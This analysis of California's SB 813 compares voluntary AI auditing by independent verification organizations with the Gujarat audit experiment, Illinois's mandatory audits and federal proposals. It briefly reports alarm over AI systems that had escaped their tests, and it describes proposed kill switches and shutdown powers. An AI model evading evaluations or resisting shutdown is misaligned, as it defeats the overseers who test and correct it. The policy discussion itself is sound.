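Under California's law, a company still chooses its auditor and pays it directly, which is the arrangement this experiment replaced. The law bans payment based on results, which removes the most direct form of pressure, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still go easy on a client to keep its business. The law also lacks some of the limits that had already failed in Gujarat, such as the three-year limit on auditing the same plant.

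How far the findings apply to AI is less certain. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also cautioned that the results might not hold in other industries. Pollution has a legal limit, and a second technician can measure it again a week or two later. AI has few agreed limits, and two competent teams might disagree about how dangerous a model is.

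Audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and a plant that failed to file one risked losing its water and electricity. California's law is voluntary, so a company that disliked its assigned auditor could go without an audit. In Fathom's favor, an AI company may buy an audit to convince skeptical customers, whereas Gujarat's plants had little reason to want accurate reports because the regulator barely used them.

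Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on professional rules alone. The random rechecks look like the easiest part to copy. The Government Operations Agency could have a second team repeat some of each IVO's tests, if the contracts gave that team access to the same model. The law does not require rechecks, and without them the agency would struggle to spot an auditor that was too easy on its clients.

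### What independent testing costs

AI auditors may depend on developers for more than fees. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI when it investigated an incident involving the company, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on the California State Senate's website. It used the credits on a model from the same family as the one involved in the incident.

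California's payment rule allows fees at market rates and bans fees that depend on the result, but it does not clearly cover free credits. The agency could address them under its broader duty to consider whether an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgment. A ban would be a mistake if it left only the richest auditors able to investigate the largest models. Disclosure would be a sensible minimum, and a shared fund would be better.

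In its June 2026 policy framework, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with government money or pooled funding so that they do not depend on any single developer. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat. Anthropic's support is more notable because it would itself be subject to such evaluations. However, pooled money from developers would still leave evaluators dependent on the industry as a whole.

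Fathom's workshop in Paris in February 2026 addressed the practical obstacles through expert panels and a simulation of how regulators, developers and verifiers would work together, including in a crisis. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports a consensus among participants in favor of competing, government-licensed verifiers. This agreement is not very surprising, since Fathom convened the event and Hadfield gave the opening address.

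The panelists said current evaluations are incomplete, because a typical test uses a handful of prompts while real failures can emerge over conversations hundreds of turns long. Testers also tend to look for harms they already know how to measure. The panelists thought the tools were improving quickly and that AI would speed up the work. But an IVO that used today's standard tests could be honest and independent and still miss a serious fault.

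They also found that demand for independent checks was too weak to support a large market, and that venture capitalists were reluctant to invest without evidence that the market could grow. A small market makes the payment problem worse, because an auditor with only three clients may not survive losing one over an unfavorable report, whereas an auditor with hundreds could.

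## What the enacted law does and where the model has spread

SB 813 passed only after McNerney dropped the legal protection and then the state commission that replaced it. The enacted law gives a state agency criteria for recognizing a good AI auditor, but it does not require anyone to hire one.

### How a stalled bill passed

On May 12, 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee put SB 813 on its suspense file, where California's fiscal committees set aside bills that may cost the state a lot. It held the bill there on May 23, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The committee didn't have to explain its decision, but its staff had warned of possible costs to the state.

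Political conditions became more favorable over the following months. In June 2025, experts convened by Governor Newsom published a report on advanced AI. McNerney later described independent evaluation as one of the report's main recommendations, which linked the idea to the governor. That year Newsom also signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so auditors would have written commitments to check.

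The version that McNerney revived in January 2026 placed the new commission inside the Government Operations Agency. The commission would designate IVOs to certify models and applications, much as MROs would have. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7. TechNet complained, in a letter quoted in the Senate's floor analysis, that the scheme "lacks clear incentives." The complaint was fair, because a certificate no longer gave a developer any special protection in court.

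In the Assembly, McNerney joined forces with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired its privacy committee and had her own bill on AI auditors, AB 1405. The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 did too. It moved the commission to a different agency and told it to write two tiers of standards, which the Assembly committee's analysis describes:

- A minimum compliance standard would test whether an AI system met the requirements of California law.
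- An advanced safety standard would test whether it substantially exceeded them, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results.

IVOs, which the committee called "super-auditors," would specialize in the advanced standard. Independent experts could propose advanced standards for the commission to evaluate. This preserved much of Fathom's idea that private experts should keep improving the rules, but left the final decision to a public body.

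On August 24, six days before the final vote, McNerney removed the commission and both tiers. The Assembly then suspended one of its rules to withdraw the bill from committee, and LegiScan records no committee vote on the rewritten text. The Assembly passed it on August 30 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes that day without opposition. (LegiScan's history counts 37 votes in favor and its roll call 39.)

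The late rewrite removed much that was useful. The commission would have stated which kind of AI system each published standard covered, so a court could have seen which standard applied to a case. The enacted law leaves that unclear. The advanced tier would also have given careful developers a state-approved way to show customers that they did more than the law required, one of the few rewards left once the legal protection was gone.

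In return, the bill became easier to support. Seven senators voted against it in January and none did in August, although the summer's hacking incidents may also have changed some minds.

### What the law requires

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write its rules for IVOs. It must publish its criteria with a statement that they are not a state endorsement of any AI system, and it must report its working groups' findings to the Legislature.

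An IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation, and the law sets no date for designating the first IVO. If the agency takes all the time the law allows, the Legislature may not receive an IVO's report until 2029 or later.

Developers have no corresponding duties. The enacted text states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. If a developer does hire one, the law also does not require it to give the IVO access to particular models or records, fix the faults the IVO finds or publish the report. Under the 2025 bill, an MRO could have withdrawn a certificate that the developer valued. Under the enacted law, a developer can keep a damning assessment private unless its contract with the auditor or another law prevents this.

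Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The two laws overlap, but the registry is for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, while designation as an IVO recognizes expertise in judging how risky a system is.

The definitions in SB 813 blur this distinction. An IVO must be an "AI auditor," which the law defines by reference to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But another clause lets an IVO register with the agency without auditing legal compliance. A laboratory that only tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore not know whether it qualifies. Such laboratories have some of the expertise the law is meant to attract, so the agency should settle this early.

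### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

By July 2026, SB 813 had the support of the digital-rights group Oakland Privacy, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, and child-safety groups such as Children Now. The committee also lists Fathom and its advocacy arm, Meridian, as separate supporters.

Some of this support was for a stronger bill than the one that passed. The Alliance praised the standing commission and the advanced safety tier. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, wrote in favor of a central body to oversee AI policy. McNerney removed the commission and the tier seven weeks later, so the letters are poor evidence of either group's view of the final law.

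Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both campaign for AI safety, said they would support the bill if McNerney amended it. Encode did not want the governor to choose nearly all the commissioners. McNerney agreed to let each house of the Legislature appoint one, but the August rewrite made that concession meaningless.

The consumer lawyers and the CITED coalition, who had attacked the legal protection in the 2025 bill, were on the Senate's list of opponents in January but not on the Assembly's in July. The January list may have included groups whose letters were about the older text. Even so, removing the protection had met the two groups' main objection.

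Industry groups remained opposed. TechNet argued that California's idea of exceeding compliance would add to a patchwork of state rules, and that developers could face technically incompatible "best practices" in different states. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether the commission's standards would be advice or regulation in practice. If they were regulation, it said, the state should follow its usual procedures for public comment and court review.

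The Chamber's question was a good one, because an official standard can influence courts and customers even when it is voluntary. TechNet's complaint is less persuasive because the law is voluntary. A developer that found California's standards incompatible with another state's could decline an audit in California, though it might lose some customers. The enacted law also directs the agency to accept, where practicable, work done for similar requirements elsewhere.

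The trade groups also argued that AI auditing was too immature for the state to rely on. The Alliance for Secure AI argued instead that, because no reliable standards existed for deciding who was qualified to test advanced AI, the state should start by creating some. The Assembly committee leaned toward the Alliance's view. It noted that legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to require AI audits. An earlier version of SB 53, for example, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The committee saw the main obstacle as the lack of a framework for deciding who could do the audits and to what standard. SB 813 starts to supply that framework, which is a reasonable defense of the law even though it doesn't require developers to do anything.

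OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear among SB 813's supporters in the July list, though according to the committee, both publicly backed the Illinois bill that makes audits compulsory. Industry groups resisted SB 813 even though its audits are voluntary. OpenAI belongs to one of these groups, the Business Software Alliance, which raised objections in August, but a trade group's letter need not reflect the view of every member.

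### Are voluntary checks too weak?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding AI regulation modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models above a certain level of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

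Anthropic had been more cautious in 2024. It expected the law to require third-party testing eventually, but thought that nobody yet knew what the standards should be and that building a prototype was the way to find out. Its 2026 framework would require developers to bring in an independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review, noting where it disagreed with the company.

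Anthropic might gain from rules that bind its competitors too, since a company that pays for thorough testing on its own can fall behind one that doesn't. Its argument can still be right, and the same competitive pressure is a good reason to doubt that voluntary checks will be thorough. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has the most to lose from an honest audit, and under SB 813 it can avoid one. If the model then causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will have had no say in the decision to skip the audit.

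Fathom answers that private experts can adapt quickly. In its January argument to the Senate, it compared IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules; the cybersecurity frameworks from NIST, the federal standards institute; and LEED, a rating system for green buildings. It said these showed that standards led by an industry and enabled by the state could produce both innovation and accountability.

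The accounting board is the best of these examples, but it supports the other side on this point. Federal securities law requires American public companies to follow the board's standards and have outside auditors check their accounts. LEED is closer to SB 813, since builders can usually choose whether to seek a rating. But a builder who skips the rating mostly gives up a selling point, whereas an AI developer that skips testing may put the public at risk.

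Fathom's argument is about who should write the standards, and it gives no reason to let companies ignore them. Hadfield and Clark's original market design combined private expertise with compulsory participation, so a state can have both.

A better case for starting with voluntary checks is that compulsory ones may not work yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A legal duty to pass poor tests could give false comfort, and a rushed market could fill with poor auditors. But this supports a short voluntary period with a definite purpose, such as comparing auditors' methods and learning which ones catch real faults. The commission version allowed for pilot programs to evaluate its standards, but the enacted law does not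 mention such programs.

### Newsom's executive order

On September 18, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to finish and publish the IVO requirements, eight months earlier than the statute does. It also sets a December 1, 2027 deadline, apparently for AB 1405's registry. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order followed alarm about AI systems that had escaped their tests, and that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

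The order also told the agency to study much stronger measures and report by November 16. These measures included placing IVOs inside the largest developers' labs for regular audits, having outsiders verify the safety documents those companies must already file, and requiring a "kill switch" whose reliability an IVO would keep checking. All three would give IVOs work that SB 813 does not guarantee them.

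Newsom appointed Gillian Hadfield, former White House chief digital officer Jason Goldman, and the scholars Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich to advise on the recommendations. The governor's office's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), gave Hadfield's academic posts but did not mention her work for Fathom. She was an obvious choice because she helped invent the model. But the announcement should have disclosed her connection to Fathom, because the group was considering whether the state should make it mandatory to use the kind of organization that Fathom promotes.

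Under the recommendations, released on November 18, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office contrasts this with Washington's voluntary approach, though SB 813, which Newsom had signed ten weeks earlier, is also voluntary.

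The compulsory parts of these proposals would need new legislation. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the proposals. The next governor could also withdraw the order's earlier deadlines, which would again give the agency until January 2028.

### Other states and Congress

Other governments have taken up independent checking in quite different forms. The most important difference is whether a developer can refuse.

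| | Can a developer refuse? | Who may do the checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Yes | An IVO or any other auditor the developer chooses | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No. Large developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue need an audit every year | An independent third party | Law; signed July 6, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | No. Large developers would have to retain a checker every six months | An IVO with a federal license | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
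| White House accord | Yes. Six companies have promised to hire a checker | An external auditor | Voluntary pledge; due December 31, 2026 |

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Auditors get access to whatever materials they reasonably need, the state's Attorney General can see their reports, and developers must publish summaries. This is much more than California requires. But according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits only confirm that a company is complying with its own standards. A company could therefore get a good report by following a weak safety plan.

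The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which hardly exist yet for AI. It sets conditions on auditors' independence and experience but does not appear to create a state system for approving them. California's list of IVOs could therefore be useful in Illinois, where developers will have to find credible auditors.

The federal draft would require audits by licensed auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set rules on their conflicts of interest, receive their findings and refer violations to the Attorney General. Developers would have to give IVOs prompt access to unredacted records and to staff. The draft is closer to Hadfield and Clark's design than SB 813 is, but IVOs would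 verify compliance with the Act and judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, rather than hold developers to a measurable limit on harm. It was still a discussion draft in July and does not appear to have become law since.

Smaller efforts in Ohio, Connecticut and Virginia use Fathom's vocabulary but are further from having working institutions. TechNet's letter mentioned an IVO proposal in Ohio, HB 628, and a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) reported that Connecticut was completing a set of AI provisions in mid-2026, but it is unclear how far the pilot has got. Neither state had a compulsory scheme in force by late July, when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only AI law in the country with a third-party audit requirement. Virginia has passed SB 384, which orders a study of whether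 an IVO system is feasible.

In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Its hiring deadline is four months before California's earliest deadline for publishing its criteria, so these companies will choose their first auditors under the pledge without a state list.
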